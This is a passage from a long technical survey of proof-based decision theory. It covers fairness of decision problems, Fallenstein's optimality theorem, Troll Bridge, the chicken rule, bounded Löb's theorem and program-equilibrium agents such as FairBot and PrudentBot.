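Every problem that mentions the agent's action only outside boxes meets this condition, because the formula is then a tautology. The five-and-ten problem is therefore fair. Troll Bridge is also fair, because the troll checks only whether the agent crosses and whether PA proves a contradiction.

A world that gives a payoff only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1 is unfair. The program "return 1" gets the payoff. A program that returns 1 if PA is consistent, and 2 otherwise, also takes action 1, but PA cannot prove this, so the program gets nothing. The version of Newcomb's problem above is unfair in the same way.

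Fallenstein's example of a misleading counterfactual falls between these cases. Action 1 gets 10 unless PA refutes it, and PA never refutes an action that the agent takes. The payoff therefore depends only on the action, which makes the problem fair, but it is not provably fair because GL cannot prove this. At level 1, the program "return 1" gets 10, while the program that returns 1 only if PA is consistent gets 0, because at that level PA counts as having refuted its action.

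### A fair problem that defeats any given agent

Fairness does not guarantee that some agent always does best. The argument first appeared as another variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor simulates an agent that follows some decision theory T, and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent takes one box. If T recommends one-boxing, an agent that follows T gets $1,000,000, while any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

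Some readers objected that a problem that mentions T by name discriminates against T. The discrimination is indirect. Every player faces the same boxes, and two players who take the same boxes get the same money, but only followers of T have a choice that is tied to the simulation.

Fallenstein gave a formal version. Let B be any agent that fits the framework, placed in the following world:

```
U():
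    if A() == B(): return 5
    return 10
```

Here B() is the action B takes when it faces this same world. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this action is well defined. The problem is fair because A appears only outside boxes in the world's definition. If A is B, the two actions match and B gets 5. With two actions available, either "return 1" or "return 2" takes a different action from B and gets 10. So for every agent there is a fair problem in which a one-line program does better.

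Randomising helps only a little. An agent that tosses a coin the world cannot predict will choose differently from a simulation of itself half the time. But the problem can have ten boxes, with the prize in the one the simulated agent is least likely to choose, which leaves the agent with at most a 10 percent chance of getting the prize.

One participant in the discussion thought the construction relied on a computational trick, because the winning program effectively gets the answer to a question slightly too hard for the losing one. On this view, the winner has more information but doesn't make wiser decisions, and the loser could do the same if it learned what the winner would do. A further variant is meant to answer this objection. The predictor tells a simulation of the proof-based agent that its competitor takes both boxes, and fills the second box only if the simulated agent still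 takes one box. The agent now knows what its competitor does, but the second box would be empty if it copied the competitor.

The construction works equally well against agents with or without the chicken rule, and its informal version works against any decision method that someone can simulate, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three views. Advocates of graphs or of different source code face the same problem, with a different B.

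### For every fair problem, a theory that is strong enough

Fallenstein's optimality theorem allows a different agent for each problem. For every fair problem, there is a true sentence φ such that the best-outcome-first agent, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome available to any agent.

The sentence φ states which outcome each constant program ("return 1", "return 2", and so on) gets in that world. Let o be the best of these outcomes, and let i be the first action, in the agent's search order, whose constant program gets o.

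1. The problem is provably fair, so PA proves that if A = i, then A gets what "return i" gets. By φ, that is o. The agent's theory therefore proves A = i → U = o, and the search stops at this query if it has not stopped before.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof of A = k → U = q, where q is at least as good as o. The agent then takes action k. Its theory is sound, so it really gets q.
3. By fairness, the agent gets what "return k" gets, and no constant program gets anything better than o. So q is no better than o.

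In either case the agent gets an outcome as good as o. No other agent can do better, because any agent gets the same outcome as the constant program that takes the same action.

In Troll Bridge, φ is the statement that "return stream" gets 0 and "return cross" gets 10. PA already proves the first half, and the second half is true exactly when PA is consistent. Adding φ to PA therefore gives PA+1, the theory that lets the agent cross.

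One possible objection is that φ just tells the agent the answer, since anyone who could write down φ would already know the utility of every action. Paul Christiano suggested a version that explicitly compares the agent with a competitor. If the agent's theory is sound and can prove what some other agent does in a fair problem and what outcome it gets, the proof-based agent does at least as well. This follows from step 1, with the competitor's action and outcome in place of i and o.

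Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then removed the need for a special axiom. The sentence φ translates into a formula without letters, so its truth value stays the same from some level n upwards. Since φ is true, it holds at all those levels. The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at every level below n, so ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is true at every level and GL proves it. PA+n and all later theories in the sequence therefore prove φ. To find a sufficient n, a programmer only has to count the boxes in φ, which requires knowing the text of the world but not its payoffs. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for agents that use the explicit chicken rule, which Benson-Tilsen showed is unavoidable for a broad class of agents.

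The first view's strongest result is that, in every provably fair problem, provable implication leads to the best available outcome if the agent's theory is strong enough. The agent then needs no other account of what would happen if it acted differently.

### How both results can be true

The two results fix the theory and the problem in opposite orders. The optimality theorem starts with a problem and then finds a large enough n, while the defeating construction starts with an agent, including its n, and then builds a problem around it.

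Let B in the world above be the best-outcome-first agent that searches in PA. When B itself is the agent, PA proves that U = 5, because B always matches itself. B first looks for a proof that action 1 leads to 10, then for a proof that action 2 does. Since PA proves that U = 5, it can prove either claim only if it proves that B doesn't take that action. PA proves this for neither action, so B moves on to the outcome 5 and takes action 1. The program "return 2", which doesn't match B, gets 10.

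PA+2 can prove that B takes action 1. An agent that searches in PA+2 therefore proves that action 2 yields 10, takes it, and also gets 10. But if the world compares A with this second agent, that agent gets 5. An agent that searches in PA+4 can predict the second agent and gets 10, but it fails in the world built around it.

The theorem also depends on provable fairness. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two simple unfair worlds that no single agent can win in. One gives a good outcome exactly when PA proves A = 1, and the other exactly when PA proves A = 2. The program "return 1" wins in the first world and "return 2" wins in the second. Suppose one agent, which may use a description of its world to choose its action, won in both. PA would then prove that the agent takes action 1 in the first world and action 2 in the second. But PA can also prove that if PA were inconsistent, every query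 would get the answer "yes" in both worlds, so the agent would take the same action in both. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

Critics can point again to the troll that checks whichever theory the crossing agent uses, and so keeps every best-outcome-first agent in the sequence off the bridge. As long as agents use consistent theories, everyone who crosses gets 10, so the problem is actually fair. A defender can answer that this troll reads source code, and that the agent cannot be expected to rely on a regularity its own theory does not prove. Part of the disagreement about Troll Bridge is therefore about whether a fair problem has to be provably fair.

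### What another program would get, and what this agent would get

All these results compare the agent with other programs. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls this a physical counterfactual, because it corresponds to someone replacing the agent with a different one. A logical counterfactual is about what the same agent would have got if it had returned something else. Fallenstein considers the logical kind the one that really matters. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran weighed the two on the first morning of a two-day visit by Easwaran, and chose the physical kind because it seemed easier to analyse. To their surprise, they soon had the first version of the optimality theorem.

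The two questions can have different answers even in a fair problem. In the world that defeats B, another program gets 10 by returning 2, because B still returns 1. If B itself had returned 2, its action would have been compared with 2, and it would still have got 5. So B did badly by the physical standard but as well as it could by the logical one, since no other action would have got it more. Fallenstein takes this second verdict to be intuitively clear, and it matches PA's conditionals.

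In other problems the logical standard itself is in dispute. The table compares the verdicts on a best-outcome-first agent that searches in PA:

| Problem | Would another program get more? | Would this agent get more by acting differently, according to PA? | And according to the critics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world that defeats this agent | yes | no | no |
| Troll Bridge | yes | no | yes |
| Fallenstein's misleading counterfactual | yes | no | yes |
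| Action 1 wins only if PA is consistent | yes | no answer | yes |

The agent is at fault in all four cases under the physical standard, including the one where even the critics think it had no better option, so this cannot be the standard the critics have in mind. Under PA's version of the logical standard, the agent is not at fault in the first row, which is the right result, but it is also not at fault in the next two. Defenders of proof-based agents can accept those verdicts, since they think the agent was right to be cautious, but critics see them as evidence that the standard is wrong.

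### When the agent should expect to choose well

The last row comes from Fallenstein's attempt to say when provable implication is reliable. An agent and world are fully informative if Fallenstein's definition assigns an outcome to every action. In that case, the agent is guaranteed to choose the action that is best by that definition.

The condition excludes some harmless cases. For example, if PA proves that an agent takes the $10 bill, the definition doesn't specify an outcome for taking the $5 bill. The agent still gets the best outcome, so Fallenstein also counts a world as "sufficiently informative" if PA proves that some action leads to the best outcome on the agent's list.

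The earlier example of an ambiguous counterfactual, in which action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if it is not, is a fair problem, because the world mentions the agent's action only outside boxes. For an agent that tries action 1 first, the levels come out as follows:

| Level | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | loses |
| 1 | 2 | loses |
| 2 | 1 | wins |
| 3 and above | 2 | loses |

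The agent finds no proof that either action wins, so it looks for a proof that an action loses. It finds one only for action 2 and therefore takes action 2, even though the other action would have won.

An agent that tries action 2 first takes action 1 and wins. An agent that searches in PA+1 also takes action 1 and wins, whichever action it tries first, because PA+1 proves that action 1 wins. Fallenstein does not regard the failure in PA as a serious objection, because the world is not sufficiently informative for the agent that fails, so an outsider would know not to expect a good choice from it.

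Fallenstein's misleading example and Troll Bridge are fully informative, so they give no such warning. They therefore support the second view more strongly than any ambiguous problem.

One possible repair, from the discussion of *Third-person counterfactuals*, is to say that action a would lead to outcome o if some PA+n proves A = a → U = o without refuting A = a. This gives the expected answer about the agent that lost by taking action 2. PA+1 proves that action 1 wins, and does not refute action 1, because the agent still takes it at level 2. The definition never assigns two outcomes to the same action, because the stronger of the two theories used would prove both outcomes and so refute the action.

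But it does not help with Troll Bridge. The agent that searches in PA crosses only at level 0, where the bridge explodes. Every stronger theory proves that the agent does not cross, so only PA can supply an outcome for crossing, and that outcome is still an explosion. The same is true of Fallenstein's example.

The repair also suggests an agent that starts with PA and moves to a stronger theory each time a search fails, so that its later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that this escalation is not enough when the world contains a predictor that reasons in a theory stronger than any the agent reaches. In one such world, a program that always takes the same action does better than the escalating agent.

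### What would decide between the standards

Under the physical standard, the optimality theorem settles the dispute in favour of the first view for provably fair problems. The dispute over the logical standard is harder to resolve because the definition of what an agent would have got is itself in question. If it is defined by provable implication, the agent in Troll Bridge has chosen correctly almost by definition. The critics are right if one relies on intuition instead, but they have no general rule that explains their verdicts.

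Settling this question would require a definition of what an agent would have got that does not depend on what PA proves about its choice. Under that definition, B must still be unable to escape its own defeating problem, and the definition must also cover agents that PA can fully predict, such as "return Low". One could then ask whether the optimality theorem still holds. If a proof-based agent with a large enough n always chose best by the new standard, defenders of the first view could answer their critics, at least for fair problems. If the agent failed to choose best in some fair problem for every n, a stronger theory could not repair the error, and the third view would be right that agents need something other than provable implication.

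## Second dividing question: finite searches and other reasoners

Most of the positive results so far assume that the agent has an oracle and that nothing else in its world searches for proofs. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and it may share its world with programs that search for proofs about it. In a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev recalls that algorithms with time limits came first and that the oracle was mostly a way to remove an arbitrary limit.

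### When to stop searching

Slepnev's 2010 agent works if its limit on proof length is a few lines longer than the ordinary proofs. A programmer can't choose such a limit without already knowing roughly how long those proofs are. The right limit also depends on the proof system, since two systems can prove the same theorems with proofs of very different lengths. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested that a conditional is "silly" if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise or prove its conclusion. The reply was that someone could defeat this test by maliciously changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

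Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) lets the agent work out its own limit:

```
A():
    search for proofs of "A() = a → U() = u"
        until there is at least one for every action a
    L = the length of the longest proof found
    if a proof shorter than 10^L shows "A() ≠ a" for some a: return a
    return the action with the highest u found
```

The third step, which returns a refuted action, is the chicken rule with a limit of 10^L. Suppose action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. The argument that the agent chooses correctly runs as follows:

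1. Suppose the agent first finds a spurious proof, say of A = 2 → U = 0.
2. A proof has to state its conclusion, which includes the text of U, so L is probably larger than the length of U.
3. U is simple, so the ordinary proof of A = 2 → U = 10 is much shorter than 10^L.
4. Together, the two proofs refute A = 2 in fewer than 10^L characters. The rule therefore makes the agent take an action that PA has refuted.
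5. The run is finite, so PA can also verify which action the agent took. PA is then inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, the agent therefore finds only the ordinary proofs. Nesov describes the agent as taking the first argument it finds and then defending it against close competitors. Without the rule, an argument for a different payoff might be only ten characters longer, and it would be hard to justify trusting the shorter one more. With the rule, any such competitor must be exponentially longer.

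One reader asked why a bound of L + 1 would not be enough in place of 10^L. The smaller bound stops any spurious proof that begins by refuting the action, because the refutation is part of the proof. Slepnev agreed that it should work in practice, and said that the larger bound mostly made the agent easier to reason about. The reader asked whether there were other kinds of spurious proof. The earlier choice between a sure 5 and a payoff that depends on consistency is arguably an example, since the short proof that the uncertain action yields 0 never refutes that action.

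This design replaces an arbitrary number with an arbitrary function. The agent still fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the ordinary one, and its search never ends if PA proves no payoff for some action. Its success also depends on how the programmer wrote U, because an equivalent program may have much longer ordinary proofs. Slepnev accepts this because world programs that return the same value may still pose different decision problems. The first view has a version of the chicken rule that a real program could follow, but its guarantee covers only worlds with fairly short ordinary proofs.

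### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Finite agents also need a different version of Löb's theorem. A finite agent's code may make a sentence p true if p has a short proof, but the standard theorem requires PA to prove that p is true if p has a proof of any length. Slepnev ran into this problem in *AI cooperation in practice*. A reader asked whether he could show that the proofs he relied on fit within the programs' length limit, and he had only a very rough argument that they did.

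Critch closed the gap by treating the limit as a variable. Let □[n]p mean that PA proves p in at most n characters. (This differs from □ⁿp, which applies the box n times.) Let p(k) be a statement about a program with limit k, and let f(k) be the length of the proofs it searches. The bounded theorem states:

If PA proves "for all k, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that PA proves "for all k > K, p(k)".

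The theorem requires a proof system that allows abbreviations and can write the number k in about log k characters, whereas the usual notation for PA applies the successor symbol k times. D3 must now also account for proof length. If p has a proof of n characters, PA can prove that such a proof exists in at most E(n) characters. The search length f(k) must eventually outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a sensibly designed system, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

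The proof follows the one for the ordinary theorem but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k).

1. For all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)), by a version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter. One proof covers every k, so applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. With line 1, this gives a proof of "□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)" that is longer by only about log k characters.
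3. By the bounded form of D3, □[g(k)]ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k). For large k, it is shorter than f(k), so p(k) is true by the assumption of the theorem.
5. PA can carry out lines 2 to 4, so it proves □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By line 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k).
6. Line 5 is again one proof for all large k. Each ψ(k) therefore has a proof of about log k characters, which is less than g(k), and p(k) follows.

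The theorem doesn't specify how large K is. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* confirms the result for one concrete version of PA, with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It shows that E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is weaker than Critch expected but sufficient, because the argument applies D3 only to proofs whose length is about a power of log k. Proving it took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

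### The five-and-ten error in finite programs

The bounded theorem shows that real programs can make the same mistake as the idealised ones. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 bill if it finds a proof of "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0", and taking the bill makes that statement true. Let P(k) be the same statement about a version that searches all proofs of at most k characters. PA can prove, for all k at once, that if P(k) has a proof within this limit, then P(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, PA therefore proves P(k) for all large k. These proofs have only about log k characters, so the agent finds one and takes the $5 bill.

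*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* found a similar case in the published literature. A program called DIMCID plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects if it proves, within its limit, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and two colleagues wrote in 2022 that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against every program once its limit is large enough. If PA proves that DIMCID defects, it also proves "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the premise is false. DIMCID then defects. So DIMCID defects if PA proves that it does, and the bounded theorem shows that PA does prove it. Against an unconditional cooperator, DIMCID therefore proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" even though its opponent would cooperate either way.

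### FairBot

The same kind of loop can also produce cooperation. FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program X whose source code it can read:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its behavior against itself is less obvious, because each copy seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot does against itself, without giving them a hint, and all of them answered incorrectly at first.

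Both copies cooperate. The proof works even for two versions of FairBot that don't recognise each other. Let p be "the first cooperates with the second" and q be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □q → p and □p → q, from the two programs' code.
2. If PA proves "p and q", it proves each of them separately. By line 1, both are then true. So PA proves □(p and q) → (p and q).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "p and q".

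Older designs cooperated only with programs that had exactly the same text, so adding a comment to one of two identical programs would make them defect against each other. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Two versions can even use theories that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA with the axiom □⊥, because any proof in PA is also a proof in both.

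Critch proves a bounded version for any two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates. Their limits on proof length can differ, as long as both are large enough and each program searches slightly longer when its opponent has longer code. *Math for AI safety* calls FairBot's cooperation a proof of concept, since programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people cannot.

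Both FairBot and the five-and-ten agent make a statement true by acting on a proof of it. FairBot's statement is about what its opponent actually does. The five-and-ten agent's statement includes a claim about the bill it leaves, and that claim is true only because the agent leaves that bill. PA also proves that FairBot doesn't defect against itself, and therefore proves every conditional about what FairBot would get by defecting. These conditionals don't affect FairBot's choice because it never uses them.

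Löb's theorem can lead to defection as well as cooperation. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule, defecting if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperating. By the same argument, it defects against itself. The outcome therefore depends on which statement the programmer has the program try to prove. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes a similar point about finite agents with different algorithms, for which the known solutions worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance. It adds that nobody knew how to approach games in which the players' payoffs also differ.

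FairBot shows that proofs can help programs cooperate, but it offers little support for the first view. It doesn't compare its actions, so it doesn't need to know what would have happened if it had defected. As a result, it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have got 3. FairBot also defects against every agent that uses the chicken rule, because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will, and PA cannot prove what such an agent does. The rule therefore protects an agent from spurious counterfactuals but also prevents FairBot from cooperating with it.

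### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against a program that always cooperates, which gets it the full payoff of 3.

The second test needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after its search finds nothing, and PA cannot prove that an unlimited search finds nothing. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with itself.

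In 2014 Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their tools have bounded versions and that all their theorems would hold for finite programs with the right parameters. Critch proved the results only for FairBot and similar programs, but thought the other programs probably had bounded counterparts too. The general claim is hard to establish because some programs, such as PrudentBot, need a proof that a finite search fails. PA can prove this by checking every proof within the limit, but the resulting proof may be too long for the program to find.

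For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. This is the chicken rule for a single action. If the program found such a proof, it would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So it finds none and defects. The statement "this program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k characters or fewer. A proof that the search fails could be turned into a proof that the program defects by adding a few steps, so it must also be at least about k characters long.

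Nobody knows how much longer such proofs have to be in general. For each n, PA proves that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. Any proof of this must have at least about n^ε characters, for some fixed ε > 0, but according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, it remains open whether about n characters are enough. A PrudentBot with the same limit for both tests cooperates with itself if the required proof fits within the limit and defects otherwise. The project's main table settles 69 of its 78 pairings of twelve programs. For the other nine, the project proves only which outcome would follow from each answer to the open question.

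For finite programs, a longer search can sometimes replace a stronger theory. Suppose the troll in Troll Bridge blows up the bridge only if PA has a proof of a contradiction with at most n characters. PA proves that there is no such proof, so an agent with a high enough limit on proof length can prove, without any new axiom, that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. But a troll with a much larger n will again keep the agent off the bridge, because the proof of safety no longer fits within the agent's limit. Defenders of provable implication can therefore choose a high enough limit for each finite troll, but no single limit works for all of them, just as no single theory in the sequence PA+n did.

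### Near-copies that check their actions in different orders

The 2011 agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself whichever action it checks first. An objection from 2013 shows that this order matters when two agents differ in nothing else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let A apply the chicken rule to D first, and let A′ apply it to C first. The level-by-level calculation gives:

| Level | A | A′ | Payoff to A | Payoff to A′ |
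|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and above | gives up | gives up | none | none |

At levels 0 and 1 the rule fires for both agents, and they act differently because they check the actions in different orders. At level 2, each agent finds a proof that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, since no lower level provides a counterexample. Both defect, so each gets 1. That outcome is a counterexample to "defecting yields 3", so from level 3 onwards neither agent finds a payoff for defecting, and both give up. Two agents that check D first would cooperate from level 1 onwards.

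These near-copies cannot prove that they match because PA cannot exclude the cases in which they differ. If both consulted PA+2 instead, the same problem would arise two levels higher. In the discussion of the objection, one participant suggested that the agents go through all the theorems of PA and take the first action they find refuted. That helps only if PA can prove that both agents would reach the same action first.

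The same participant had first proposed dropping the chicken rule. The agent would collect every theorem of the form "A = a → U ≥ u" and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there is no highest u. Suppose PA proves that this agent returns an error. Then PA proves that the agent takes no action, so it proves "A = a → U ≥ u" for every a and u. There is then no highest u, and the agent does return an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent returns an error.

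The objection supports the critics' complaint about the chicken rule, because the agents rely on what happens in models where the rule fires, and in those models the order of checking decides who defects. Defenders can reply that the optimality theorem does not guarantee a good result here, because each player's action depends on what PA proves about the other and so the game is not provably fair. This reply is correct, but it means that the theorem does not cover many of the games that proof-searching agents would play against each other. Advocates of the third view need a rule for how much one near-copy's action would change if the other's did, which is the same problem that logical graphs have with imperfect copies.

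### Predictors that the agent can out-compute

An agent can also do worse because it is better at finding proofs than the program that predicts it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the second box only if it finds a proof of "A = 1" with at most N characters. The agent has a much higher limit and follows the chicken rule. A comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits* gives the core of this argument:

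1. Suppose the predictor finds a proof of A = 1.
2. With a few more lines, the proof also shows A ≠ 2. The agent's search is long enough to find this proof too.
3. By the chicken rule, the agent takes both boxes, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, the predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the second box empty.
4. The agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's whole search. It then proves that one box yields 0 and both boxes yield 1,000, and takes both.

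The program "return 1" gets a million in this world. In Slepnev's own version of the problem, the predictor uses a stronger theory than the agent does, so the predictor may have a short proof where the agent has only a long one. He had a rigorous proof that the 2012 agent fails in that version too.

The chicken rule is one cause, and a difference in computing power can be another. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai describes two UDT agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, one with 10^100 computation steps and the other with vastly more. While working out the consequences of its own actions, the stronger agent is likely to simulate the weaker one and so prove what the weaker one does. Once the stronger agent treats that action as settled, its payoff from defecting is 1 higher than from cooperating, whatever the weaker agent does.

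*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version in which the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. The post describes it as worrying that the agent's theory proves "one box yields 0" but not "one box yields 1,000,000", although one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes in this version. If the problem were an ordinary spurious counterfactual, the theory would prove both statements.

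An agent modeled on FairBot can get the million by taking one box if it proves that the second box is full, and both boxes otherwise. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent takes one box, so the two programs are in the same position as two versions of FairBot. By Critch's theorem, they cooperate even if the agent's proof search limit is much higher than the predictor's, as long as the predictor searches slightly longer for agents with longer code. The drawback, as with FairBot, is that the agent also takes one box when the second box is full regardless of what it does, and so needlessly gives up $1,000.

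A payoff-comparing agent could instead decide before it has time to calculate the prediction. But this brings back the arbitrary limit. If the agent stops too early, it misses the ordinary proofs, and if it continues too long, it learns the prediction and takes both boxes.

Defenders of the first view can call the problem unfair, because the box's contents depend on what the predictor can prove and not only on what the agent does. Critics can answer that a predictor with limited resources is more realistic than one that runs the agent. The third view has no easy answer either. The agent would take one box in a logical graph with an arrow from its algorithm to the prediction, but an agent that has already calculated the prediction treats it as a known fact. To take one box, it would have to reason from an earlier state of knowledge, and there is no settled way to choose that state.

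### Worlds with other oracle users

A second oracle user can cause trouble even if it ignores the agent. Suppose the agent's opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise defects. PA is consistent, so the opponent defects, but PA cannot prove this. Defecting would get the agent 1. A best-outcome-first agent that tries D before C nevertheless cooperates and gets 0:

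| Level | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | 3 |
| 1 | D | D | 1 |
| 2 | C | D | 0 |
| 3 and above | C | D | 0 |

Defecting yields 3 at level 0 and 1 at level 1, so PA proves no single payoff for it. The agent cooperates only at levels where the opponent defects, so PA proves that cooperating yields 0. This is the only payoff the agent can prove, so it cooperates. An agent that searches in PA+1 can prove that the opponent defects, so it defects too. The problem is provably fair, and the optimality theorem applies to it as intended.

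Two best-outcome-first agents that try their actions in different orders gain nothing if both adopt a stronger theory. For the agent that tries D first, defecting yields 3 at level 0 and 1 at level 1, while cooperating yields 0 at level 2 and 2 at level 3. PA therefore proves no payoff for either action, and the same is true for the other agent. Each defaults to the first action on its list, so one defects and the other cooperates.

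Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so proving exact payoffs may seem unnecessary here. In his comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev wondered whether an agent could maximise utility without mentioning concrete values in its proofs. The obvious way to express that defecting is better is "there is a number v such that A = C → U = v and A = D → U = v + 1". This fails because the statement is true in any world where the agent takes one of the two actions. If the agent cooperates, let v be its payoff, and the second conditional has a false premise. If it defects, let v be its payoff minus 1, and the first conditional has a false premise. The statement that cooperating yields 1 more is provable in the same way.

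For the comparison to be meaningful, the agent would have to hold the opponent's action fixed while varying its own. This is correct if the opponent ignores the agent, but not if the opponent is an exact copy. Using provable implication, the agent can distinguish these cases only when PA can prove how the opponent's action depends on the agent's. When PA can't prove this, the agent needs another account of what its action would change. This need is the strongest support for the third view that comes from worlds with other reasoners.
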